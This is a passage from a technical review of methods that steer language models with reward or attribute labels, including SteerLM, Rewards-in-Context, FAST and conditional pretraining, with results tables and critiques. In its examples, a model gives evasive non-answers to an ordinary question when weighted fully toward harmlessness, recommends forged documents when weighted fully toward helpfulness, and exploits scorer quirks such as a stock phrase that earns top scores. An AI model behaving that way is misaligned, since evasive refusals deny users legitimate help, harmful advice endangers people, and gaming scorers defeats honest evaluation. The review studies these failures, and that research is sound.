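| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 1.98 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.31 | 2.67 |

In this table, a narrower top group always improves the true quality, even though the gap between score and quality widens. This depends on the noise being normally distributed. Suppose 1% of texts contain a stock phrase that always earns the highest score, whatever their quality. These texts make up 5% of the top group when there are five groups, but half of it when there are fifty. Scoring each text three times would not help, because the error is the same every time. This scorer satisfies the near-determinism condition, but the guarantee then covers only the score, not the true quality.

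Scores measure quality less reliably in later rounds than in the first. Among texts from the top-scoring fifth, the variance of true quality falls from 1 to about 0.61, while the scorer's noise on a new batch still has a variance of 1. True quality therefore accounts for only 38% of the variation in scores among new samples under the top label, compared with half in the first round. A scorer that can separate bad text from decent text may be nearly useless for ranking the decent text.

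In the example, two independent scores for the same text would have a correlation of 0.5, which is not unusually low for human ratings. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had people rate chatbot responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes. Agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.465, measured with a form of Cohen's kappa that is roughly comparable to a correlation. Clearer guidelines, at least three annotators per response and stricter quality checks raised it to 0.706, and removing the responses on which annotators still disagreed strongly raised it to 0.791. Part of the rise came from keeping the three ratings that agreed best for each response, which automatically increases measured agreement. The team excluded about half of all annotations.

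### Several attributes at once

Users often care about more than one property, so SteerLM, introduced by Yi Dong and colleagues at Nvidia in 2023, gives each response a list of scores. A developer first trains a model to predict human ratings of attributes such as correctness and humour. This model then rates the responses in existing datasets, and the developer fine-tunes a language model to produce each response given the prompt and its ratings. The developer can also sample new responses from the fine-tuned model and train on those too, but without this optional step SteerLM is a control-code method.

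In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected about 37,000 responses for this purpose. Annotators rated each one from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team then trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, with labels from the rating model. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, this model scored 7.54, compared with 6.29 for the same model trained on the same conversations without labels. The team left out the optional sampling step because it brought minimal gains in early trials, but the paper gives no figures for those trials. In the experiments of Lu and Luo and their colleagues, by contrast, sampling under good labels made a large difference.

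Some labels changed the responses more than others. Turning verbosity up from its lowest setting increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning complexity up raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1 of the American school system, a difference few readers would notice. A model can easily vary length on request, but the complexity of its response depends partly on the question.

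Requesting the maximum score was not always best. In 2023, the team requested a 4 for all five attributes by default. The responses in the 2024 dataset were about three times as long, and the team got better results by requesting a 2 for complexity and verbosity. A 4 for verbosity means what a particular dataset's annotators called very verbose, so a request that worked for one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

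Developers still use this format. *Steerable by Design* (2026) includes a baseline that puts a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels before each question. However, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* reports very high perplexity for the ALT team's adaptation of SteerLM, which trained on the model's own dialogue samples.

#### SteerLM 2.0

The original SteerLM has no step that checks whether a response matches the requested scores, so nothing corrects the model when a request goes beyond its training data. Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with SteerLM 2.0, which trains the model on its own attempts to follow a request.

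The target is the Bayes formula from earlier, with the requested attributes $a$ as the label:

$$P(y \mid x, a) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x).$$

An ordinary fine-tuned model supplies $P(y \mid x)$, and the rating model supplies $P(a \mid x, y)$. The rating model outputs one number per attribute, so the team uses a Beta distribution to spread each number over neighbouring levels. For example, a predicted rating of 3.2 out of 4 becomes a distribution around 3.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

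Nobody can sample directly from the target distribution, so the original SteerLM model $Q'$ writes ten responses to each prompt under the requested attributes. Each response $y_i$ gets a weight for how much the target favours it,

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\, P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid x, a)},$$

and another, $b_i = Q_\theta(y_i \mid x, a) / Q'(y_i \mid x, a)$, for how much the model in training, $Q_\theta$, favours it. After scaling each set of weights to sum to 1, the developer updates the model along the gradient

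$$-\sum_i (w_i - b_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid x, a).$$

At the start, $Q_\theta$ equals $Q'$, so every $b_i$ is 0.1. A response with a $w_i$ of 0.4 becomes more likely, and one with a $w_i$ of 0.02 becomes less likely. The update stops once each $b_i$ matches its $w_i$, so it doesn't lower the probability of bad samples without limit.

The experiments say little about whether this fixed the original problem. The team trained and tested SteerLM 2.0 with one request only: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Other combinations would need training of their own, and the paper doesn't report how closely the responses matched even this one. It reports general quality, starting from Llama 3 70B:

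| Training | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without labels | 7.96 | 39.6 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored 0.11 higher than its predecessor on MT Bench, which the team had also used to choose between checkpoints. On Arena Hard, which has harder questions and a margin of error of about 2.5 points, there was no difference between the two.

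### From preferences to target scores

SteerLM requires a target score for every attribute, but many users could more easily give relative weights, such as caring twice as much about harmlessness as about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning can use these weights by maximising a weighted sum of the rewards, but every new set of weights requires another training run. *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one model on labelled text and converts the user's weights into target scores at generation time.

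RiC starts with an offline stage, in which one reward model per goal scores every response in an existing dataset. The developers rescale each goal's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, write each response's scores into its prompt to one decimal place, and fine-tune on all the responses, good and bad.

Few of these responses score well on several goals at once, so an online stage produces more of them. For 20,000 prompts, the developers request the maximum for every reward except one, for which they draw a random value. They do this to target the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no reward can rise without another falling. They score the new responses with the reward models and discard any that fall below the 70th percentile on every goal. If two rewards were independent, this would remove 49% of the responses. The developers add the rest to the training data, labelled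 with their actual scores. In an ablation, most of the improvement from this stage came from the new samples, and the filter added only a little.

Then comes the translation. Suppose there are $N$ goals with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The simplest rule would request the share $w_i$ of each reward's range. But a user with two equally important goals would then get a request for middling scores on both, when they presumably want high scores on both. Yang and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. They maximise $\sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the share of the range to aim for, under a constraint that stands for the trade-off between the goals. If the constraint is that the squares of the $z_i$ add up to at most 1, the answer is

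$$z_i = \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}.$$

A looser constraint limits each $z_i$ separately to 1. The solution is then to request the maximum for every goal, whatever the weights, so the team added a rule by hand to make the requests depend on the weights again. With this rule, the team requests the maximum for any goal with $w_i \ge 1/N$ and the share $N w_i$ for the others. The main experiments use this version.

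| Weights | Simple rule | Sum-of-squares rule | Rule used in RiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50%, 50% | 71%, 71% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 70%, 30% | 92%, 39% | 100%, 60% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 90%, 10% | 99%, 11% | 100%, 20% |

Both of the team's rules beat the simple one in tests and performed about equally well.

The maximum in this table is about four standard deviations above the average response. With equal weights, RiC's request is therefore for a response that scores extremely high on two rewards at once, and the dataset contains practically none. The coverage condition fails, so the guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues does not apply. The request seems to steer the model toward higher rewards more than it describes the response the model will produce. Yang and colleagues found that the rewards obtained rose with the rewards requested, and they suggest that the model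 can extrapolate beyond its data. This is more plausible for RiC than for Quark, because RiC's labels are numbers, whose order the network can learn, while Quark's are unrelated tokens.

In experiments with Llama 2 7B, the team varied the weights and plotted the average rewards for each setting. RiC's curve showed better trade-offs between rewards than those of two baselines in tests on dialogue and on summarising Reddit posts. One baseline used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for every set of weights. The other, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per goal and averages the models' parameters. The same reward models labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of RiC's lead could come from learning their quirks, although the baselines trained on the same rewards.

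When a user asked how to get a bank job under a false identity, the model recommended forged documents if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it gave ordinary advice about applying for a job. With all the weight on harmlessness, it kept repeating that it didn't understand the question. Reward models often give evasive answers a good harmlessness score, so a user who puts all the weight on harmlessness will get such answers. The team also warns that a malicious user could put no weight on harmlessness.

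RiC claims to need only about 10% of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning does. RiC with two online rounds took 153.2 hours, compared with 622.7 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477.1 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning figure covers five sets of weights, or about 295 hours each. A developer who needs only one set would therefore save about half the GPU-hours, and one who wants to offer twenty would save far more than 90%. RiC's offline stage alone took 54 hours and already gave a respectable curve.

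### Combinations that hardly occur in the data

RiC did not work well when the two rewards were positively correlated. Yang and colleagues tested it with two preference models trained on similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and with the length and reading level of summaries, which had a correlation of 0.35. Varying the weights no longer produced a clear front. They suspect that the model learned the correlation, followed one label and ignored the other.

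The rewards, rather than RiC, may partly explain this result. If two rewards rank nearly all outputs the same way, there is little to trade off, and even a perfect method would produce a very short front. The failure matters more when a user wants one reward high and the other low. For example, a specialist may want a summary that is short but technical, and in most collections the technical texts are also long.

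Samples that score high on one reward and low on another become rarer as the positive correlation between the rewards increases. If two normally distributed rewards are independent, 2.5% of samples are at least one standard deviation above average on the first and at least one below on the second. With a correlation of 0.60, only 0.17% are. When rewards conflict, samples that score high on both are scarce, and RiC's online stage is designed to add more of them.

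Some labels are so closely correlated that a user can't sensibly set them independently. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. A linear fit predicts a helpfulness of about 0.1 for a response with a correctness of 0, and actual ratings typically differ from the fit by 0.4. The interface would still let a user ask for a correctness of 0 and a helpfulness of 4, and the model's output would be unpredictable. Developers can check for this problem before release by counting the training samples near each combination that users can select.

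### Reward-weighted guidance

*Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) presents a method that does not require choosing a target. It suits users who know how they would trade one property against another but don't know which combinations are attainable.

It builds on classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, with a label $a$ in its input and without one, and the method exaggerates the difference:

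$$\log p_{\text{guided}}(v) = \log p(v \mid y_{<t}) + \gamma \big[ \log p(v \mid a, y_{<t}) - \log p(v \mid y_{<t}) \big] + C.$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary labelled model. Setting $\gamma = 2$ squares the label's effect on each token before rescaling by $C$, so a token that the label would make one-twentieth as likely becomes one four-hundredth as likely. The model must also be able to write without a label, so developers leave the labels out of some training examples.

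The reward-weighted version uses many labels at once. It draws a set $S$ of attribute profiles from real examples and computes the user's reward for each profile. It then standardises these rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives every profile a weight $A(a)$. The next token comes from

$$\log p_{\text{guided}}(v) = \log p(v \mid y_{<t}) + \frac{\gamma}{|S|} \sum_{a \in S} A(a) \big[ \log p(v \mid a, y_{<t}) - \log p(v \mid y_{<t}) \big] + C.$$

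Profiles the user would like have positive weights, and the rest have negative ones. Because the weights add up to zero, the unlabelled terms inside the sum cancel. With two profiles, the sum is a multiple of $\log p(v \mid \text{better}) - \log p(v \mid \text{worse})$, so it favours tokens that are more typical of the better profile. The formula doesn't require a text that matches any single profile, and a user can change the reward function without retraining.

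Peysakhovich and Berman derive the formula as an approximation to a known ideal, which favours each token according to the average reward of the texts that could follow it. One step of the derivation uses Jensen's inequality, which requires non-negative weights. The standardised weights they use in practice break this requirement, so the theory motivates the method but does not fully prove it. The method also weights profiles by how common they are in general, rather than by how likely they are given the text so far. To limit the damage from such approximations, it only allows tokens that are reasonably likely under the unlabelled model.

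They tested guidance on molecules, written as strings in a standard chemical notation. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10 billion tokens of these strings, each preceded by a list of the molecule's properties, such as weight and solubility. On average, a generated molecule had more than 95% of the requested properties. They then wrote 24 reward functions with the help of Claude Opus. Each combines up to four properties and is simple enough that they could work out the ideal profile by hand. They compared guidance with requesting the ideal profile directly and with reinforcement learning. On their scale, 0 is the average reward without steering and 1 is the reward of the ideal profile.

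| Reward function | Direct request | Guidance, 64 profiles | Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| High drug-likeness, low fat-solubility | −0.14 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Small but drug-like, with many hydrogen-bonding sites | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Signs of low toxicity | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Low polar surface, high fat-solubility | 0.89 | 1.16 | 2.10 |
| Average of all 24 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

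The direct request beat guidance for 20 of the 24 functions, so a user who knows a realistic target should ask for it. The table lists the four exceptions, though the gap in the second row is too small to mean much. In the clearest exception, asking for the ideal profile gave worse molecules than asking for nothing. Peysakhovich and Berman explain that these functions reward a high value of one property and a low value of another, although the two usually rise together. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in RiC. The explanation fits the last exception less well, because molecules with a low polar surface tend to be fat-soluble anyway. That reward function has no upper limit, but the researchers capped its target at values found in ordinary molecules, so guidance may have gone past the cap.

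Guidance leaves the model's weights unchanged but, like other forms of decoding-time control, requires more computation during generation. The model makes a prediction for every profile at every token, so 64 profiles require 65 predictions per token, where normal generation needs one. Using fewer profiles reduces the computation but also lowers the average reward, from 0.56 with 64 profiles to 0.44 with 8 and 0.16 with 2.

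The researchers partly offset this drawback by training the model for 50 steps to imitate its own guided output, which gave later reinforcement learning a head start. Repeating this imitation training during reinforcement learning was unstable. They believe the labelled predictions were out of date, because the model was by then writing different molecules from the ones it had learned the labels on. Quark avoids this problem by relabelling its pool every round.

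Peysakhovich and Berman did not test the method on ordinary prose. They say the usual preference datasets leave little room for trade-offs, since attributes such as helpfulness and humour are mostly independent and harmful responses are rare. Yang and colleagues found a usable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in one of these datasets, so a test on prose seems possible, though it would be harder than one on molecules. Software calculates a molecule's properties from its formula and gets the same answer every time, whereas the attributes of a chatbot's response come from human raters or from a model that imitates them. Each of these labels is partly noise, and guidance would add up the differences between dozens of them.

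## When the prompt outweighs the label

A label can also fail because the prompt favours a different output. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) trained BART-base, a small text-to-text model, to write news headlines. A label in the input specified either a short headline, of up to about 55 characters, or a long one. The model produced the specified length 89.6% of the time when the label matched the length of the article's original headline, but only 64.1% of the time when it didn't. For example, given an article about an earthquake app and a label for a short headline, it wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?", which has 62 characters.

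### Why the model neglects the label

Editors wrote the headlines in the training data, and Chai and colleagues labelled them afterwards by length. Headline length depended partly on the article. A classifier given only the article predicted the length of its headline with 73% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Longer articles were slightly more likely to have longer headlines, and articles containing words such as "saildrone" tended to have short ones. The model can therefore learn to infer the length from the article. In causal inference, this link between label and headline through the article is called a backdoor path. A user who sets the label freely creates combinations of article and label that were rare in training.

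A model that fitted the training data exactly would follow the label for every article despite the correlation, because each label comes from the headline itself and is always right in training. In practice, training only weakly encourages a model to use a label that the article already predicts. Using the label can reduce the expected training loss on an article by at most the entropy of the label given that article. This is 0.69 nats if both lengths are equally likely, 0.33 if 90% of similar articles have long headlines, and 0.06 if 99% do. The training data also contains few examples of the rare combinations of article and label.

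Chai and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks, each with nine labels. In one, the model wrote the next sentence of a meta-review (a summary of a conference paper's reviews), and the label set the sentence's purpose, such as praise or criticism. In the other, the model wrote search ads for web pages, and the label set the selling point, such as price or location.

| Task | Label guessed from the prompt | Always guessing the commonest label | Obeyed when label matched the original | Obeyed when it did not |
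|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 73% | 64% | 89.6% | 64.1% |
| Meta-reviews | 33% | 13% | 90% | 75% |
| Search ads | 36% | 23% | 76% | 65% |

Part of the gap for headlines may instead arise because short headlines may be harder to write. Nearly two thirds of the original headlines were long, so most mismatched labels asked for a short one. This can't explain the whole gap, because if the article made no difference, the model would have to produce long headlines when asked more than 120% of the time to account for both figures.

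### Resampling and generating the missing examples

Chai and colleagues tested two ways to weaken the correlation before training. Inverse-propensity resampling makes rare combinations of prompt and label more common:

1. Train a classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone.
2. For each training example, note the probability that the classifier gives to the example's actual label. This is its propensity score.
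3. Draw a new training set with replacement, choosing each example with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its propensity.
4. Train the labelled model on the new set.

Feedback-aware self-training (FAST) writes the missing examples instead:

1. Train a labelled model on the original data.
2. For each prompt, generate one output under every label except the one that the original text has.
3. Classify each output and discard it if it doesn't have the requested attribute.
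4. Add the remaining outputs to the original data and retrain.

Suppose a dataset has 100 articles about technology and 100 about sport, each with one headline. Suppose also that 60% of the headlines generated for FAST pass the filter.

| Training set | Technology, short | Technology, long | Sport, short | Sport, long | Length guessed from the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 80% |
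| Resampled | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| FAST | 64 | 96 | 88 | 72 | 57.5% |

Resampling removes the correlation completely, but only by repeating examples. The 50 short technology headlines are copies of the same 10, and on average about 52 of the 90 long ones never get drawn. FAST keeps every original headline and adds 120 new ones, but some correlation remains because the filter removes 80 other new headlines.

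FAST can also create a new correlation. In the example, the model wrote 54 of the 64 short technology headlines but only 6 of the 96 long ones, so the short label on technology articles now also correlates with machine-written text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns more generally that automatic rewriting can introduce new spurious correlations while removing old ones.

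In the real headline data, the classifier's accuracy on the training set fell from 80% to 52% after resampling and to 59% with FAST. Chai and colleagues appear not to have retrained the classifier between these measurements. Since it also supplied the propensities, its accuracy was almost certain to fall to near chance after resampling, and a newly trained classifier might still find a correlation.

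### Results on the three datasets

The next table shows how often each method produced the requested attribute, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs. Chai and colleagues tested headline generation on articles for which 103 students had written equal numbers of short and long headlines. GeDi favours tokens typical of the requested label during decoding, and its variant GeDi+x also uses the article when scoring tokens.

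| Method | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Search ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 78.0 ± 0.7% | 76.5 ± 1.9% | 68.1 ± 1.2% |
| Resampling | 79.0 ± 0.5% | 71.2 ± 6.8% | 70.1 ± 1.4% |
| FAST | 82.5 ± 0.5% | 87.1 ± 0.7% | 80.5 ± 0.2% |
| GeDi | 78.5 ± 0.6% | 74.9 ± 5.3% | 83.3 ± 4.6% |
| GeDi+x | 82.7 ± 0.6% | 83.7 ± 0.6% | 77.9 ± 0.9% |

Resampling gained one or two points on headlines and ads. On meta-reviews it averaged lower than the label alone, though the interval is too wide to be sure it did harm. It also slightly lowered ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with human-written references, on all three tasks. Repetition is a likely cause. The meta-review data contain only 24 training sentences in which the chair disagrees with the reviewers, and with exact propensities each would appear more than 20 times in a resampled set of the original size. When Chai and colleagues instead drew 10,000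 headlines without replacement, favouring rare combinations, accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 71.9% for a random 10,000, and ROUGE did not change significantly. Resampling also gives extra weight to mislabelled examples, because a wrong label tends to look improbable for its prompt.

FAST beat the plain label on all three tasks without a loss of ROUGE beyond the margin of error. Among the decoding-time methods, GeDi+x matched FAST on headlines in both accuracy and ROUGE. GeDi had a higher average on ads, although its interval includes FAST's result. Its ROUGE-1 score on ads was 23.2, close to the 22.9 of a model with no label, while FAST scored 28.1. For ads, FAST took 85 hours to train instead of 30, but it then generated 150 ads a second, compared with 8 for both versions of GeDi.

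### What the filter's errors do

Without the filter, control accuracy fell by 9 points on headlines, 7 on meta-reviews and 12 on ads. Headline accuracy dropped to 73%, lower than that of the model trained without generated data. The filter normally discarded 38%, 25% and 40% of the outputs on the three tasks, respectively. If those outputs are kept, the model trains on examples such as long headlines labelled "short" and learns to rely less on the label.

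A filter can also be wrong. Suppose that 64 of 100 generated texts have the requested attribute. A filter that judges 90% of texts correctly accepts about 58 good texts and 4 bad ones, so 6% of the accepted texts have the wrong label. With a filter that judges 70% correctly, the share is 19%, still well below the 36% without a filter. Rejecting good texts does less damage, but it leaves more of the original correlation in place.

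Chai and colleagues got a result consistent with this when they replaced their filters with simple word-count classifiers. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 79% to 66% on meta-reviews and from 70% to 58% on ads. Control accuracy dropped less, from 87.1% to 86.1% on meta-reviews and from 80.5% to 76.6% on ads.

On these two tasks the normal filter was also the classifier that measured control, so FAST could gain by learning the classifier's quirks. This problem doesn't arise for headlines, where the filter was an exact rule about length. Human judges provide a better check for the ads. They found the requested selling point in 58.4% of FAST's ads and 52.1% of the label-only model's, each with a margin of error of 2.3 points. This 6.3-point improvement is about half the 12.4 points that the classifier measured. The judges also rated FAST's ads slightly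 better overall, and found no improvement in control from resampling.

Even a perfect filter can't make every label suitable for every prompt. In an example from Chai and colleagues, the label requires a meta-review sentence about the authors' rebuttal, but the input mentions no rebuttal, so a model that follows the label has to invent one.

*Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (2024) extends the idea to several attributes at once. It describes how a model can learn a stereotype when two attributes usually occur together in its training data. The method balances the attributes with artificial vectors in the model's internal representation of texts, instead of generating new training texts.

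### The same fault with reward labels

A prompt can predict a reward, just as it can predict a headline's length. When Quark sorts the whole pool together, the top label rarely appears in front of a quarrel prompt like the one described earlier. Computing quantiles within each prompt removes this correlation. A language model doesn't control its prompt, just as an agent in a game of chance doesn't control every event. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) takes a similar approach for such agents, labelling their play by a quantity that doesn't depend on events outside their control.

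Like FAST, Quark generates text under the top label for every prompt, but it keeps the failures under their true labels, while FAST discards them. Suppose 2 of 100 samples from quarrel prompts are in the top group, and so are 20 of the next 100, which are generated under the top label. Quark keeps the other 80, so 22 of 200 samples, or 11%, have the top label. FAST would discard the 80, leaving 22 of 120, or 18%. Quark's relabelling avoids the contradictory examples that hurt FAST without its filter, but it leaves more of the correlation between prompt and label in the data.

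A developer could also apply inverse-propensity resampling to the pool. Quark's equal draws from each quantile don't do this, because they balance the labels across all prompts together rather than within each kind of prompt. The weights could become extreme. A top-labelled sample with a propensity of 1% would get a weight of 100, even if the scorer had rated it highly by mistake.

Sometimes the label should have little effect. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses models that imitate only their successful attempts, which is also the ideal behaviour under a "pass" label. At any point in a text, let $Q$ be the chance of success after each possible next choice and $V$ its average under the old model. If the new model makes one choice and the old one finishes the text, the chance of success rises by $\Delta$, and

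$$\frac{\Delta}{V} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{V}\right)^2.$$

The middle term measures how far the new model's probabilities $\pi_+$ have moved from the old ones $\pi_0$. In Russo's example, two equally common choices succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, because the choice hardly matters.

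Suppose a whole continuation counts as one choice, and 1% of the continuations of a quarrel prompt pass. If the judge passes that 1% at random, the formula gives zero and the label should change nothing. If 1% are calm and always pass while the rest always fail, the formula gives 99, and the label would raise a perfectly trained model's pass rate from 1% to 100%. If the label has no effect in this second case, the model has failed to learn it. A developer can tell the two cases apart by rescoring the texts that passed to see whether they pass again.

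### Tests of newer models

Recent tests mostly use models without reward labels and instruct them in ordinary language, but they show that strong associations still override requests. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite existing texts. They used fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1. Most requests asked for changes to three of the four, such as a longer, more formal text with less varied vocabulary. The steering error is the distance between the requested scores and those of the rewritten text.

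Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when it had to raise or lower difficulty and formality together, and 0.535 when it had to move them in opposite directions. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model showed a similar weakness. The formulas allow the two to change independently, because formality depends on parts of speech and difficulty on the length of words and sentences.

Chang and colleagues also measured side effects, as the share of a text's movement that was at right angles to the requested change. Suppose a user asks only for difficulty to rise by 0.4, and the model raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. The side-effect score is then $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.71$. The median for Llama 3.3 70B, the best model on this measure, was 0.718. When a request involves several attributes, the score also counts changing them in the wrong proportions, not just changing attributes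 that the request didn't mention. Side effects remained even when the prompt told the model to change nothing else.

In other tests, models followed prompts less well when the request went against their usual output. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports that nine models, including small Llama and Qwen models, scored an average of 99.2% when prompted for a formal style and 41.5% when prompted for an informal one. In a small experiment in *SENSESHIFT* (2026), GPT-4o mini's story endings leaned positive even when it was prompted for negative ones, and adding "very" made little difference.

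*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions that contradict common training conventions, such as writing code without comments or giving a deliberately wrong answer. On its English questions, o3 scored 75.7%, GPT-5 73.7% and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model 30.4%. The Qwen3 version that reasons before answering scored 49.2%, so reasoning may help a model follow such instructions. The test is a looser parallel to a prompt outweighing a label, because the instructions conflict with the model's training rather than with the content of the prompt.

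Stronger control can also increase side effects. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) made text more positive by adjusting internal features of diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Adjusting more features made the text more positive but also disturbed its topic and style more. *RealControlBench* (2026) compared steering methods on three models and found that improvements in the requested behaviour can come with lower accuracy. No method was consistently best, and ordinary prompting remained a strong baseline.

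Chang and colleagues found that models can often produce suitable rewrites but rarely do. The best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 on a single attempt. They then trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning on difficulty and formality alone, giving extra weight to source texts with rare combinations of attributes, much as inverse-propensity resampling does. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while the average side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Before training, the model had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which produces no side effects.

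Training also nearly closed the gap in side effects between requests that move the two attributes together and requests that move them in opposite directions, from 0.114 to 0.005. Most of the gap closed because the score for joint changes, the easier requests, worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for opposite changes improved only from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues nevertheless present the smaller gap as better separation of the attributes.

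## Labelling text from pretraining on

Quark, ALT and RiC all introduce labels after pretraining. By then the model has learned to predict how text like its training data continues, and it must also learn to follow labels in a comparatively short training run. Developers can instead label the pretraining corpus, so that the model trains with labels from its first update.

Conditional pretraining uses labels to divide existing text into groups. It is not self-training, because the model never trains on its own samples, so the developer gets only the one reweighting that a fixed dataset allows. CTRL was an early example whose labels mostly named the text's source. Later projects have tried labels that grade the text or describe its content.

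### The case for starting early

A standard model trains on insults, private addresses and sloppy code in the same way as on everything else, so imitating them becomes part of its default behaviour. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue that fine-tuning is a poor way to undo this, because large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data. They also cite evidence that deleting the unwanted text before training makes models less capable and less robust, and can amplify social biases. If the text stays in the corpus under a label, the model can learn from it without learning to write that way by default.

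Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put the first half of the argument more bluntly in *Safety Pretraining*: "alignment is *not* unlearning". But labelling isn't unlearning either, because the model still learns the unwanted text, and anyone who can set the bad label can ask for it, as with Quark. Early labelling might change how the model behaves when nobody asks for such text.

### Five objectives and three tasks

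Korbak and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They trained each model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, for one of three tasks:

- **Toxicity.** A classifier called Detoxify scored every sentence of a general text collection.
- **Personal information.** A detector counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers in the same kind of text.
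- **Code style.** A checker counted violations of Python's official style guide in every line of a collection of programs.

Despite the paper's title, no person scored the training text. For each task, the team compared standard training with five objectives that use the scores:

| Objective | What happens to low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | The model trains on it normally, after a "bad" token |
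| Filtering | The developer drops documents with a low average score |
| Unlikelihood training | The loss lowers the probability of each of its tokens |
| Reward-weighted regression | The model trains on it with a smaller weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but the weight depends on how the reward compares with a learned prediction |

Conditional training minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots),$$

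where $x^i$ is a sentence or line and $c^i$ is its good or bad token. Placing a token before every segment worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. That may help to explain why Gehman and colleagues, who labelled documents, gained so little from their toxicity tokens.

The model learns to predict the labels as well as the text, so after a rude sentence it could write the bad token itself and carry on in the same style. To prevent this, Korbak and colleagues began each sample with the good token and set the probability of the bad one to zero throughout. For toxicity and personal information, they also blocked further good tokens, so only the opening had a label. For code, they let the model write a good token before each new line and deleted these tokens afterwards.

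They then drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training. The same scorer had labelled the training data, so some of this thirteenfold drop may reflect its quirks.

Conditional training was the only objective on the Pareto front in all three tasks. The front compares the misalignment score with the model's divergence from GPT-3, a rough proxy for capability. Filtering also did well and gave the best code style, but it had the largest capability penalty on code and personal information. The team kept the number of training tokens fixed, so the filtered models were trained repeatedly on the remaining documents, which may account for part of the penalty.

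The two weighted methods improved the scores only slightly. For toxicity, this may be because the settings for reward-weighted regression still train the model to imitate toxic text. The method multiplies the training signal from each segment by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the negative of the toxicity probability and $\beta = 1$, so a segment that is certainly toxic keeps 37% of the weight of a harmless one.

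#### Was it the timing?

Korbak and colleagues compared early labels with late ones by taking standard models that had seen 50% or 90% of the data and using feedback only for the rest, about 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. Conditional training from the start ended at 1.3 detected items of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for the longer fine-tuning run and 2.3 for the shorter one. The shorter run's rate was about 1.8 times that of training with labels from the start, a little less than the "two to three times" that the paper claims. The models that had labels from the start were also clearly better on toxicity.

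Models labelled from the start were also more robust. In tests on personal information, one such model took ten rounds of automated adversarial testing to reach as bad a score as a fine-tuned model had after one. Its score was still getting worse after the tenth round, so early labelling slowed the failures but did not stop them.

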